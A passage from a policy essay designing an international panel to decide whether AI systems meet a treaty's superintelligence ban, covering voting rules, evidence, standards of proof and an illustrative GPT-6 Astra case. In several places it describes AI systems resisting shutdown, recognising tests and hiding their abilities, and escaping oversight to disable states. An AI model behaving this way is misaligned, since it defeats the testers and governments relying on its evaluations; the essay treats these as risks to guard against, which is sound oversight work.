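The panel's finding would also affect what governments believe. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous enough to justify sabotage, and would attack if that estimate reached 30%. Suppose also that the panel condemns 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of harmless ones. If the panel condemns this system, the rival's estimate should rise to about 47%, and it attacks. The attack makes the panel's finding that the system would upend stability come true, even though the system is still more likely than not to be harmless. A clearance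 would lower the estimate to about 2%.

A panel could calm governments as well as alarm them. Kreps, in her own chapter, argues that the greatest danger is a long period when states are unsure what their rivals have, and a trusted panel could shorten it. But members would be tempted to clear a destabilizing system if they expected an honest finding to start a war, and governments would soon stop trusting clearances. One warning sign would be that the panel's determinations followed diplomatic relations more closely than test results.

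*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making a country's AI industry resilient enough to deter attacks on it. This resilience could make a determination by the panel less likely to provoke an attack, since rivals would gain less from one. It would also make it harder for the parties to stop a state that ignored the panel.

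### The Security Council's version of the question

International law already provides for a judgement of this kind. Article 39 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council determine that there is a "threat to the peace", a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Council can then impose sanctions or authorise force. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and in 1995 the appeals judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia called it "more of a political concept".

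The Council has used this freedom to consider who holds a weapon. In 1977, it determined that South Africa's acquisition of arms was a threat to international peace, although many other states were buying similar arms. The Council could not have reached that conclusion by examining the weapons, because it was judging the apartheid government and the likely consequences of arming it.

The Council can also acknowledge openly that its finding will have consequences, because the finding is meant to allow action. Governments are accountable for those consequences. A panel of scientists would have much less standing to tell a great power that its laboratory endangered world peace.

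But a Council decision needs nine votes out of 15 and fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it. Those five include the United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, and a permanent member can veto an Article 39 finding about itself. The veto would be a problem even if the Charter defined the term precisely.

### Four ways to draft the third part

Suppose a model can disable the reference state and keep running despite the efforts of the reference laboratory's staff. One nuclear-armed party keeps the only copy under guard for a year, then publishes the weights for anyone to download. The table shows how four versions of the treaty would treat the model, assuming a system must meet every part that remains in the definition.

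| Who decides the third part | While one state holds the model | After open release |
|---|---|---|
| The panel | Uncertain, since members must predict whether the holder could dominate its rivals and whether they would attack first | Uncertain for new reasons, since the monopoly has gone but anyone can use the model |
| Nobody, because the treaty presumes it once a system meets the other two parts | Banned, unless the holder can rebut the presumption | Banned, and the holder can no longer point to its guards |
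| A political body | Probably not banned if the holder has a veto | Probably banned, if the former holder agrees |
| Nobody, because the treaty drops it | Banned | Banned |

None of the four can recall the copies once people have downloaded them, so a version that leads to a ban only after release has failed.

Leaving the third part to the panel allows the most consideration of circumstances, but technical experts would have to predict what governments will do. A developer also couldn't tell in advance whether the treaty banned its model, since an election abroad might change the answer.

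A presumption that the holder has to disprove avoids most of this. The holder will probably argue that it has peaceful intentions and would accept penalties for breaking its word. Patell and Guest explain that such promises may not convince anyone, because the gains from dominance could exceed any penalty the state had accepted beforehand, and a later government might want to use the model differently. The treaty should therefore not let a holder rebut the presumption with promises. The holder could then argue little except that the model fails one of the other two parts, so the presumption would have almost the same effect as dropping the third part but leave more room for litigation.

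A political body is suited to making political judgements, but it should not decide what the treaty bans. A great power with a veto could use it to protect its own superintelligence. If no state had a veto, a majority could condemn a rival's harmless system, and it would be unfair to imprison a developer for failing to predict the vote.

Dropping the third part is the best option. The definition would then miss one kind of system, an AI that escapes oversight and can destroy a state's nuclear deterrent but can't disable its government, armed forces or essential services. The treaty can cover such a system by counting the loss of a deterrent as a compromise of national security. The sample clause nearly does this, but it requires that two or more states lose the ability to deter an attack, and one should be enough. If Fearon is right, the panel will seldom be able to establish such a loss.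 But the clause makes it an alternative to disabling a state, so failing to prove it wouldn't clear a system that can disable a state.

International stability would still belong in the preamble, which courts and the panel can use to interpret the rest of the treaty. Governments would also have to consider it when they respond to a determination. For example, they might let a rival's inspectors watch the holder dismantle the model, so that the rival has less reason to strike first.

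## Choosing the panel and its voting rule

Once the treaty mentions international stability only in its preamble, the panel's questions are mostly technical. Experts should answer them, but someone has to choose the experts, and a government that expects the evidence to go against it will try to influence the appointments.

### What the published plans offer

No published plan seems to describe in detail a panel that represents the parties and applies the three-part test. The test comes from ControlAI's campaign statement, which doesn't specify who would apply it. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) proposes that member states use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone who tries to build superintelligence, but doesn't explain who would establish that a system qualified. *An international treaty to implement a global compute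 cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that relies on limits on training compute, which the parties would review at least once a year, and leaves the creation of an international agency to later negotiations. The summary of *A Narrow Path*, a longer ControlAI plan, proposes international institutions that can survive geopolitical rivalry but doesn't mention a panel. A proposal for a coalition of middle powers focuses on red lines and the penalties for crossing them.

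A short note from Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that the United States commit in advance to pause frontier AI development for a month when an "intelligence explosion" begins. The term refers to a period when AI greatly speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. Technical benchmarks would serve as guidelines, but a panel of leading experts would make the "ultimate decision" that the explosion had begun. The note doesn't cover who would appoint these experts or how they would vote.

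Another plan gives the job to existing national AI safety institutes. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* proposes that they judge how close to losing control is too close. It argues for the "conditional" treaty that Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) recommended in *International Agreements on AI Safety* after reviewing proposals made since 2023. The institutes have the advantage of already employing testers, but each belongs to a government, and most states don't have one.

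A drafter therefore has to design the panel by combining features of other bodies. Two committees have long experience applying multi-part definitions when powerful states disliked the result.

### A health emergency that most of the committee opposed

Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every state, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an international emergency. The event must be extraordinary, endanger other states through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. All three conditions must be met, as in the three-part test.

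For each outbreak, the Director-General picks an emergency committee from a standing list of experts. Every state can put one person on the list. The committee should include at least one expert nominated by the state where the outbreak is happening, and that state also presents its view. The Director-General makes the decision after receiving the committee's advice.

In June 2022, the committee on mpox, a viral disease then spreading through Europe and the Americas, advised against declaring an emergency. When it met again on 21 July, six members favoured a declaration and nine opposed one. Two days later, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency anyway, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support. By then, 75 countries and territories had reported more than 16,000 cases but only five deaths.

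Members who favoured a declaration argued that the outbreak met the definition, because the virus was spreading in new places and in ways that scientists poorly understood. Opponents replied that the disease wasn't becoming more severe and that almost all the patients were men who have sex with men. Some also feared that a declaration would stigmatise those men. The virus did go on to spread, as the supporters had expected, but the opponents were right that it would seldom kill. By the time Tedros ended the emergency in May 2023, countries had reported more than 87,000 cases and about 140 deaths.

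Stigma is a serious concern, but it isn't part of the definition of an emergency. Some members were evidently asking whether WHO ought to declare an emergency as well as whether there was one. Members of an AI panel would be under more pressure to mix the two questions, since they might expect their finding to ruin a company or start a war. The treaty should require them to vote separately on each part of its definition and give reasons for each vote. A member who believed that a system met every part could then clear it only by contradicting the evidence on a specific part.

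Tedros could overrule nine experts partly because WHO's emergency recommendations aren't binding, so states that disagreed with him could ignore them. A determination under the treaty, by contrast, would shut down a system that might be worth more than some parties' yearly output. If one official could impose that against the advice of most of the panel, governments would focus on controlling that official.

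### A pesticide whose largest producer objected

The Stockholm Convention restricts toxic chemicals that last for years in the environment. Its review committee has 31 members. Governments nominate experts in assessing or managing chemicals, and the conference of the parties appoints them. Africa and Asia and the Pacific have eight seats each, Western Europe and a group of allied countries have seven, Latin America and the Caribbean have five, and Central and Eastern Europe has three.

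The committee first checks whether a chemical persists, builds up in living things, travels long distances and does harm. Some of these criteria have numerical thresholds. For example, a chemical counts as persistent if half of it is still in the soil after six months, but the committee can also accept other evidence of persistence. If the chemical passes, the committee studies the risk in more depth, considers possible controls and makes a recommendation. It tries to reach consensus at every stage, and if it can't, it decides by a two-thirds vote. The conference of the parties then decides whether to restrict the chemical.

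In 2007, the European Union proposed listing endosulfan, an insecticide used on cotton and many other crops. India was the largest producer, and the Indian member of the committee disputed that endosulfan met the criteria. The committee could not reach consensus, so it voted in 2008 to continue its review, and in 2010 it recommended a worldwide ban. The parties agreed to the ban in 2011, once the text allowed temporary exemptions for particular crops and pests.

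If the committee had needed consensus, one member from the main producing country could have ended the case in its first year. The voting rule worked even though governments had chosen every member. The later stages are a worse model for AI. Exemptions that allowed a few more years of endosulfan use on cotton were tolerable, but exempting a superintelligence for medical research would leave its capabilities unchanged. The convention also lets a state reject a new listing, or declare when it joins that no new listing will bind it without its consent. An AI treaty can't offer that choice, because the state most likely to use it is the one that has built the system. The whole process also took almost four years, which would be far too slow for AI.

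### Who appoints the members

Bodies that oversee dangerous technology allocate seats in very different ways. The table also includes the governing bodies of the two organisations that carry out inspections for the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

| Body | Members | How they get their seats | Who has the last word |
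|---|---|---|---|
| WHO emergency committee | Experts, chosen for each outbreak | The Director-General picks them from a list | The Director-General |
| Stockholm review committee | 31 experts put forward by governments | All the parties appoint them, by region | All the parties |
| IAEA Board of Governors | 35 states | 13 mainly for advanced nuclear technology, 22 by election | The Board, which reports breaches to the UN Security Council |
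| OPCW Executive Council | 41 states | By region, with some seats for states with large chemical industries | The Council, under the conference of all parties |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them | Nobody, since it only reports |
| Council in MIRI's first draft | 15 states | Five for the Security Council's permanent members, ten by region | The Council, usually by majority |
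| Council in MIRI's second draft | The United States and China at first | The draft names them | Both states, which must agree |

The UN panel is the newest of these bodies and the only existing one that deals with AI. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two can share a nationality or an employer. According to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, they come from all five UN regions, and Yoshua Bengio is a co-chair. In their preliminary report, the members warn that there is no scientific guarantee that AI will stay under human control, and they find that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down.

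The panel was willing to risk offence by publishing such a conclusion, but it can be frank because no government has to act on what it writes. Even so, the United States voted against the appointments in the General Assembly in February 2026, so drafters shouldn't expect it to accept a similar appointment method for a panel that could ban American products.

If governments appoint members directly, they will tend to choose loyal ones. If an official such as the UN Secretary-General appoints them, states will suspect the official's motives. The groups that nominate judges for the International Court of Justice may each propose up to four people, but no more than two of their own nationality. A treaty could similarly require every party to nominate one national and one foreigner, have a committee of scientists remove anyone unqualified, and let all the parties elect the panel from the rest.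 Governments would still trade votes, but a candidate whom nobody abroad trusted would struggle to win.

### Region or expertise

If panel members were chosen only for their knowledge of AI, most would come from the United States, China and a few other rich countries. The panel would be judging those same countries' systems, so the other parties would reasonably object. Choosing members only by region could leave the panel with nobody able to tell a weak test from a strong one.

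The nuclear and chemical agencies compromise by reserving some seats for states with advanced industries. MIRI's first draft reserves five for the permanent members of the Security Council, but permanent membership is a poor guide to which states have advanced AI industries. Those states owe their status to the outcome of the Second World War, and Russia is one of them although its AI companies are far behind the leaders. Any fixed list of leading AI states could become just as outdated.

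However, these are councils of governments, which need powerful members because they make political decisions. The panel has to understand evidence, so it would be better to require technical expertise of the members than of the states they come from. A Kenyan grid engineer, for example, may be a better judge of whether an attack would disable a state than a Californian who designs AI models. The treaty could divide 15 seats by region and require a mix of skills across the panel, such as at least four members who have attacked or defended large networks, four who have tested AI systems, and two who have run a power grid or a hospital network.

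Some regions may have few candidates with the right skills at first. The treaty can fund training, but it shouldn't leave seats empty in the meantime, because a panel without African or Latin American members would have trouble persuading governments there to enforce its determinations.

### Independence from governments and companies

When governments send experts to speak for them, national interests can shape even technical definitions, as the talks on autonomous weapons show. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes a dispute in 2025 over whether an autonomous weapon must identify, select and engage targets, or only select and engage them. India, Japan and Singapore wanted all three, partly to keep guided missiles out of the discussion. Most other states thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it.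 In another disagreement, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", which most states wanted to delete. According to Bruun and colleagues, these "seemingly technical disagreements" reflect states' vested interests in how many weapons a future agreement would cover.

Panel members should therefore serve as individuals. A single long term, perhaps six years, would help, since a member who can't be reappointed has less reason to please anyone. Only the other members should be able to remove a member, and only for misconduct. A treaty can't stop a government from threatening a scientist's job or family at home, though it could offer members residence in the state that hosts the panel.

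A secret ballot would also protect members from punishment by their governments, which wouldn't know how they voted. The panel would publish the number of votes on each side and the reasons, but not the names. However, nobody outside the panel could then notice if a member always voted with their government. Publishing the names after ten years would help historians more than the parties to the treaty, but it would give members some reason to care how their votes will look.

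Independence from companies is harder to secure. Many of the best-qualified people have worked for an AI developer, own shares in one, or rely on one for research funding and access to models. Even the suspicion of such ties can be damaging, as WHO found during the 2009 influenza pandemic. It kept the names of its emergency committee members secret to shield them from pressure, and critics then accused it of hiding ties to companies that made vaccines and antiviral drugs. A later review found no evidence of malfeasance but criticised how WHO had handled conflicts of interest. WHO now publishes the names.

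The AI panel should do the same and also disclose its members' financial interests. Members should sell any shares in AI developers and take no money from them during their term or for two years afterwards. A ban on everyone who has ever worked for a developer would exclude too many people who know how developers might cheat. Someone who left a company three years ago could serve but should sit out cases about that company and its close competitors.

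### Secret and proprietary evidence

The panel will need to examine model weights, training records, security alerts and perhaps intelligence reports. Its members will include citizens of rival states, and a detailed account of how a model broke into an electricity company could nearly serve as instructions for repeating the attack.

MIRI's *Summary* of its second draft suggests having international staff inspect a developer's code and data in person at the secure site where training takes place, under supervision and with a log of what they saw. Details of their model tests would stay secret by default, and only summaries would circulate. The full text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), notes that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the specifics of inspections to later arrangements between each state and the IAEA.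 An AI treaty could do the same, provided it set a minimum standard to keep the most powerful parties from negotiating weaker inspections for themselves.

A small technical staff would therefore run the tests and see everything. The 15 panel members would receive a report, question the staff and visit the secure site if they wanted to check a result, but they would not take away weights or working attacks. A member with no right to see the underlying records would have to trust the staff completely, so the treaty should guarantee that right to every member, including citizens of countries that are rivals of the developer's. States will resist this. IAEA practice lets a state refuse individual inspectors, and the parties will probably demand something similar. The treaty could let them refuse a few members of the testing staff, but not members of the panel, because that would let them choose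 their judges.

No determination should depend on evidence that some members can't see. Secret intelligence about a rival's model can be a reason to test it, as Senator Warner's claim about Mythos was, but the panel should decide the case on the test results.

### Deciding or advising

Existing bodies rarely let scientists make the final decision. WHO's committees advise an official, the chemicals committee advises the parties, and IAEA inspectors report to a board of governments. In 2005, that board found Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations by 22 votes to one, with 12 states abstaining. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* similarly suggests a council for key political decisions, a commission for scientific advice and another mechanism to settle disputes. In MIRI's second draft, either the United States or China could veto the technical body's decisions.

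Governments have a reason to prefer this. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a council of AI safety experts whose approval would let the parties relax limits on AI development. Finke expects states to object that such a council limits their sovereignty, which would make them less likely to join. For example, a state might worry more about unemployment than about rogue AI, while the council worried more about rogue AI. The parties might also all be more cautious than the council, or all less cautious.

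Finke's objection is strongest when the council has to make a broad judgement, such as how likely AI is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years. He suggests that states could instead choose specific problems beforehand and ask the council whether researchers had solved them. The same idea helps the panel. If the treaty fixes the reference state, the reference laboratory and the required success rate, the parties have already made most of the value judgements, and the panel only has to determine whether a system meets the standard. Its members could still disagree about the evidence, but a state's views on unemployment would be irrelevant.

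The panel should therefore decide whether a system meets the definition, and governments should decide what to do about a party that refuses to comply. If the parties insist on some political control, they could copy the chemical weapons treaty's rule on short-notice inspections, which go ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop them. A determination would then stand unless three quarters of the parties voted to set it aside. A developer's government could get a plainly absurd determination overturned, because most other states would side with it, but it couldn't protect its own system with only a few allies.

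The treaty would probably lose some members because of this arrangement, possibly including the United States. But if the panel only advised, the states with the most advanced AI could ignore its advice when it mattered most, and the other parties would have accepted limits on their own research in return for very little.

### How many votes

The council in MIRI's first draft has 15 seats. Suppose a panel of that size needs a two-thirds majority, or 10 votes, to determine that a system is superintelligent, and that each member judges independently and is right 80% of the time. If the system is superintelligent, the panel will reach that determination about 94% of the time. If it isn't, the panel will wrongly determine that it is in only about one case in 9,000.

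If four members vote no because their governments told them to, the other 11 have to supply all 10 votes, so at most one of them can make a mistake. The chance of condemning a superintelligent system then drops from 94% to about 32% (0.8¹¹ + 11 × 0.8¹⁰ × 0.2). If the vote had to be unanimous, the panel would condemn such a system only about 3.5% of the time even if nobody took instructions (0.8¹⁵), and a single member instructed to vote no would reduce that to zero.

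Governments can also tell members to vote yes in order to damage a rival's company. The table gives the chance that the panel condemns a system under each rule.

| Votes needed out of 15 | Superintelligent, no instructions | Superintelligent, four told to vote no | Harmless, no instructions | Harmless, four told to vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (simple majority) | 99.6% | 84% | 0.4% | 16% |
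| 9 | 98% | 62% | 0.08% | 5% |
| 10 (two thirds) | 94% | 32% | 0.01% | 1.2% |
| 15 (unanimity) | 3.5% | 0% | Almost never | Almost never |

Requiring nine votes would be safer than requiring two thirds. Many treaties use a two-thirds rule, and it works well for an independent panel, but it makes a block of four members very powerful. With a nine-vote rule, the panel would identify a superintelligent system 62% of the time even if four members voted together to clear it. It would also wrongly classify a harmless system as superintelligent 5% of the time if four members voted together for that result. This error is less serious than a false negative, which may leave a superintelligence running, because the developer can ask for another test.

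Under a two-thirds rule, making the member from the developer's own country sit out the vote achieves nothing if the country's three allies still vote no. Fourteen members would be voting, two thirds of 14 rounds up to 10, and the other 11 members would still have to supply all 10 votes. If the three allies sat out too, the panel would need eight votes out of 11, and its chance of getting them would rise to 84%. But a treaty can't easily specify who counts as an ally.

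A larger panel has a similar limitation, because the extra seats help only if they go to people the developer's country can't influence. With 31 members, as on the chemicals committee, two thirds is 21 votes, and a block of four reduces the chance of success only to about 71%. If the developer's country could influence eight of the 31, roughly the same share as four of 15, the chance would fall to about 13%.

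Unanimity can be useful when inaction is the safe outcome. In MIRI's second draft, large training runs that are still lawful need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so a single objection stops the run. But if the panel had to be unanimous to determine that a system is superintelligent, a single objection would protect the system. If two members had to agree and each was right 80% of the time, they would condemn a superintelligent system 64% of the time, and never if the developer's government always refused. The treaty has to specify what happens to a system when the panel can't agree. If the panel needed 10 votes either to condemn or to clear, and four members always voted no, it would do neither in about two thirds of the cases involving a superintelligent system.

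### When everyone reads the same report

All these figures assume that members make mistakes independently. That is unlikely under the arrangements for secret evidence, because fifteen people who read the same report from one testing team will tend to make the same mistakes. If a system recognised the tests and hid its abilities, every member would see the same results, which would understate what the system can do.

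Suppose this happens with 15% of superintelligent systems, and that all 15 members are then fooled. With the other 85%, each member is right 94% of the time, which keeps the average at 80%. A two-thirds vote would now succeed about 85% of the time instead of 94%, a modest loss. The block of four would do less harm, because the other members rarely disagree with one another. With the block in place, the panel would still succeed about 73% of the time.

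The damage is far greater for harmless systems. If a flawed test misled every member in 15% of those cases, the panel would wrongly condemn about 15% of harmless systems, compared with one in 9,000 if the members erred independently. No voting rule can prevent this, since even requiring a unanimous vote fails when everyone has the same wrong information. The public would find a 15–0 vote overwhelming, although it might provide little more evidence than one member's opinion.

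The panel would gain more from a second testing team than from extra members. The two teams should build their own reference networks, use different methods to draw out a model's abilities, and compare results only after both have finished. Panel members should write down a provisional view before they meet, because otherwise the first confident speaker may persuade the rest.

Nobody knows whether real members would be right 80% of the time. The parties could find out by having the panel judge practice cases with known answers, such as a model that testers had secretly trained to hide its skills, or a weak model that scored alarmingly high because it had seen the test answers. If members made different mistakes, the panel could rely on voting to correct them. If they all failed on the same cases, the staff would know which tests to replace.

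## From referral to ruling: how the panel would decide a case

A real case, unlike a practice one, puts money and prestige at stake. The developer wants to release its system, rival governments want to stop it, and both will exploit any step the treaty leaves vague. The illustrative timetable below assumes a panel of 15, a nine-vote rule and two testing teams.

| Day | Step | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
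| 0 | Referral | A party, the developer, a whistleblower or the panel's staff |
| 2 | Decision on interim restrictions | Three panel members, drawn by lot |
| 10 | Handover of the model and records | The developer |
| 10–50 | Testing | Both testing teams, separately |
| 53 | Hearing | All members, the developer and the referring party |
| 60 | Ruling | All members |
| 75 | Last day to appeal | The developer or any party |
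| 105 | Decision on the appeal | Appeal judges who took no part in the ruling |

### Who may refer a system

Any party should be able to refer a system, but the treaty can't rely on parties to do it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years. Accusing another state is politically risky, and the accuser may be the next to face inspectors. The panel's own staff should therefore be able to open a case, for example when a model exceeds a listed score in an outside test.

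Developers should also have to refer their own systems as soon as they can't rule out that a system meets the definition. If the duty began only when they were sure, a company could delay referral by postponing its tests. Twenty-seven days before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the system had reached the company's Critical level for cyber capability, but it confirmed this only two days before release.

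Miotti's 2023 draft treaty defines a whistleblower as someone who reports unlawful or dangerous AI development to the state where it is happening or to "a trusted international agency". The option of reporting to an agency matters more, because the state may be funding the project.

Three panel members would screen each referral within 48 hours. They should ask for specific evidence, such as a test result, a leaked record or an incident, because a government's suspicion isn't enough.

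### Restrictions while the case is open

A developer could make the ruling useless by publishing its model's weights during the case. The treaty therefore needs interim restrictions and must state that they are binding. In March 1999, the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to do everything it could to delay the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, until the court had decided a case Germany had brought. Arizona executed him the same day. The court didn't rule that such orders are binding until 2001.

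An interim order would stop the developer from releasing the system, training it further or copying it to new sites. If the system is already on sale, the three members could let existing customers keep using it under monitoring, because suddenly cutting off a hospital or a bank can also do harm.

Anti-doping rules are a useful model for interim orders. Sports bodies suspend an athlete as soon as a sample tests positive for certain substances, before any hearing, and the athlete can have a second sample analysed. People accept this because the suspension is temporary and the second test comes quickly. An interim order should also be temporary, lapsing after 60 days unless nine members renew it. Otherwise, a slow panel could ban a system by never ruling on it. The 60-day count should pause while a developer withholds evidence.

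### Evidence, testing and the hearing

By day 10, the developer would have to give the testing staff access to

- the model, a version that doesn't refuse requests, and copies saved earlier in training;
- a list of every place where a copy exists;
- training records and transcripts, including the model's written reasoning;
- security alerts, with a record of how staff responded; and
- every outside evaluator's report, published or not.

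Some of this material already exists. The contents page of OpenAI's system card for Astra lists alignment tests by AISI and by Apollo Research, a company that looks for deceptive behaviour in models. More such reports should follow, because six American companies promised to work with independent evaluators in a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so a panel might struggle to compare different companies' reports. The treaty proposed in *New AI safety treaty paper out* would make audits of models and information security compulsory, which would at least ensure that records existed before anyone had a reason to alter them.

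The treaty also has to specify what happens when a developer refuses to provide evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, over mines that had damaged British warships off Albania, the International Court of Justice let Britain rely on indirect evidence because Albania controlled the waters. But when Britain withheld naval orders, citing secrecy, the court drew no conclusion against it. AI developers and their governments will often plead secrecy too, so the treaty should allow the panel to assume that withheld evidence would have counted against the developer.

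Testers should disclose the conditions of each test to the parties before it starts, because the conditions can affect the score as much as the model does. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, when the test wiped its reasoning after every move, and 99.9% when it could keep that reasoning. The panel should use scores from tests that let the model keep its reasoning, because a real attacker would let it remember what it had tried.

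The hearing would be closed, because the evidence could help attackers. The developer could question the testers and demand that they repeat any test that counted against it. One staff member should be assigned to argue against whatever the test results suggest, since a referring party can't be relied on to point out that a system looks harmless only because the test was poor.

### How sure the panel has to be

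Let *p* be the probability that a system meets the definition. If the panel restricts the system, it risks a false positive, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of that error. If it clears the system, it risks a false negative, with an expected cost of *p* times the cost of that one. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

*p* > cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

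If a false negative is 99 times as bad as a false positive, the threshold for restricting a system is a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%, that it is superintelligent. If the panel restricted 100 systems that each had a 1% chance of being superintelligent, it would on average restrict 99 harmless ones to stop one dangerous one. The harm done by the 99 false positives would equal the harm avoided by stopping the dangerous system.

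| Cost of a false negative, compared with a false positive | Restrict if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 91% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 99 times | 1% |
| 999 times | 0.1% |

The first row matches the old maxim of criminal law that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. Civil courts in many countries use something like the second row.

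A ratio of 99 isn't extreme. Suppose that holding back a harmless system for 60 days costs its developer and users $5 billion. The ratio then implies that missing a superintelligence costs $495 billion, which is within the range that OpenAI's own framework counts as severe harm, and the overthrow of a government could cost far more. But the ratio depends on which losses the parties count. If the delay also held up medicines, raising its cost to $50 billion, the same $495 billion would give a threshold of about 9%. States with leading AI companies will count more of the losses from delay than states without them, so negotiators should write an agreed figure into the treaty.

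The standard of proof should depend on the consequence. Locking a model away prevents most of the danger, and the panel can reverse it. Destroying the weights and prosecuting the developer add less safety and are hard to undo. For those further steps, the two errors may be about equally harmful, which gives a threshold near 50%. The treaty could therefore set two standards, 1% for restrictions and "more likely than not" for a determination that a system is superintelligent.

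### Could rivals block any system?

Critics can fairly object that a 1% standard would let a government block any foreign product by referring it on launch day, since nobody can prove that a new model has less than a 1% chance of having a dangerous ability.

A rival couldn't get most products restricted just by referring them, because the panel sets the probability. A translation program wouldn't come near 1% however often a rival complained about it. The treaty could also discourage tactical referrals by making the referring party accept the same interim restrictions on any of its own systems that score as high in the same tests. That would deter states with similar AI industries from making such referrals against each other, but it wouldn't deter a state whose companies are too far behind to have such systems.

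The objection is stronger for the most advanced systems. In the earlier example, a model has a 10% chance of being able to escape oversight. One clean test lowers that to about 2%, and a second, independent clean test lowers it to about 0.5%, so the model passes. But if dangerous models recognise the tests and pass them 90% of the time, the panel would need about 45 independent clean results to get below 1%, and it would never have that many independent tests.

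A 1% standard could therefore keep many frontier models off the market until testing improves. Campaigners for a ban may welcome that. Governments that expect a narrower restriction should know this before they sign, and if they can't accept it, they should openly choose a lower cost ratio. Otherwise they will pressure the panel to report lower probabilities.

### Each part or the whole

The original test has three parts. If each part is 80% likely to be met and the parts are independent, the chance that all three are met is only about 51% (0.8³). Under a 75% standard, the system would meet the definition if the panel applied the standard to each part, but not if it applied the standard to the whole test. Lawyers call this the conjunction problem.

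Joining the parts with "or" creates the reverse problem. If each of three independent parts is 30% likely to hold, no single part is more likely than not to hold, but the chance that at least one does is about 66% (1 − 0.7³).

The parts probably aren't independent, because a system clever enough to defeat a state's defences is more likely to be able to escape its operators. If each of the three parts has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, so members should not just multiply the probabilities. They could first estimate the chance that a system can escape, and then how likely it would be to disable a state if it can escape. If those estimates were 80% and 90%, the chance of both would be 72%.

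Voting can produce a similar contradiction. Suppose that on a 15-member panel, five members think a system meets only the first of two required parts, five think it meets only the second, and five think it meets both. Each part gets ten votes, enough under a nine-vote rule, yet only five members think the system meets the definition.

The panel should apply the standard to the definition as a whole and decide the case by a vote on the whole definition. It should keep the separate votes on each part on the record as reasons. A member who accepted every part but rejected the whole would then have to explain why.

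### What the ruling does

The two standards allow three outcomes. If the panel puts the probability that a system is superintelligent below 1%, it clears the system. If the probability is above 50%, it determines that the system is superintelligent. In between, it makes no determination and the restrictions continue, but nine members must renew them every 60 days and the developer can ask for new tests at any time. The drawback is that a developer could spend years under restrictions without anyone finding that it had broken the treaty, but requiring a yes or no would force the panel to rule even when the evidence supports neither answer.

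After the panel determines that a system is superintelligent, every party would have to stop the system from running in its territory, secure the weights and trace the copies. No party should destroy them until the appeal is over.

Some developers will be in states that refuse to comply or never joined. According to its summary, MIRI's second draft allows sanctions and asset restrictions, and acknowledges a right to "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations" if other methods fail. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, would have the parties "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against development in states outside the treaty. A panel's finding shouldn't authorise force by itself, because a 51% probability that justifies locking up a model is far too low to justify a missile strike on a data centre.

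Appeals should be limited to whether a test was faulty, a panel member had a conflict of interest or the panel broke its own rules. If the judges found such a problem, they could send the case back to the panel. The ruling should stay in force during the appeal, because otherwise a government could avoid it by appealing. By December 2019, the United States had blocked so many appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body that it could no longer hear cases, and losing governments have since appealed to it knowing that it can't rule against them.

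Clearances should expire after six months, because people find new ways to use old models. Developers whose systems remain banned could ask for a review once a year, or sooner if states had improved the basic defences the definition refers to.

### What delay costs

Sixty days is very fast for an international body. But if the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it would grow eightfold (2³) during a twelve-month case. Models might manage two-hour tasks on the day of the referral and 16-hour tasks by the ruling. Over 60 days, the increase would be about 40%.

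METR says its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so beyond that point the parties couldn't be sure how much AI had advanced during a case.

An interim order would freeze the model under review but not its competitors. AISI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the leading models by four to six months, according to Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as reported by Help Net Security. A twelve-month case could therefore end with a ban on one company's model at least six months after open-weight models of similar ability had appeared.

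The panel can meet a short deadline only if its tests are ready before the referral. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt.

Running the tests is cheap by comparison. GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A hundred such runs would cost about $43,000. They would take nearly six months one after another, but a few days if the testers had enough copies of the range to run them all at once.

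### An illustration: the case of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is a good example because OpenAI and outside testers have published a lot about it. No treaty or panel exists, and the probabilities below are assumptions that a real panel would replace with its own results.

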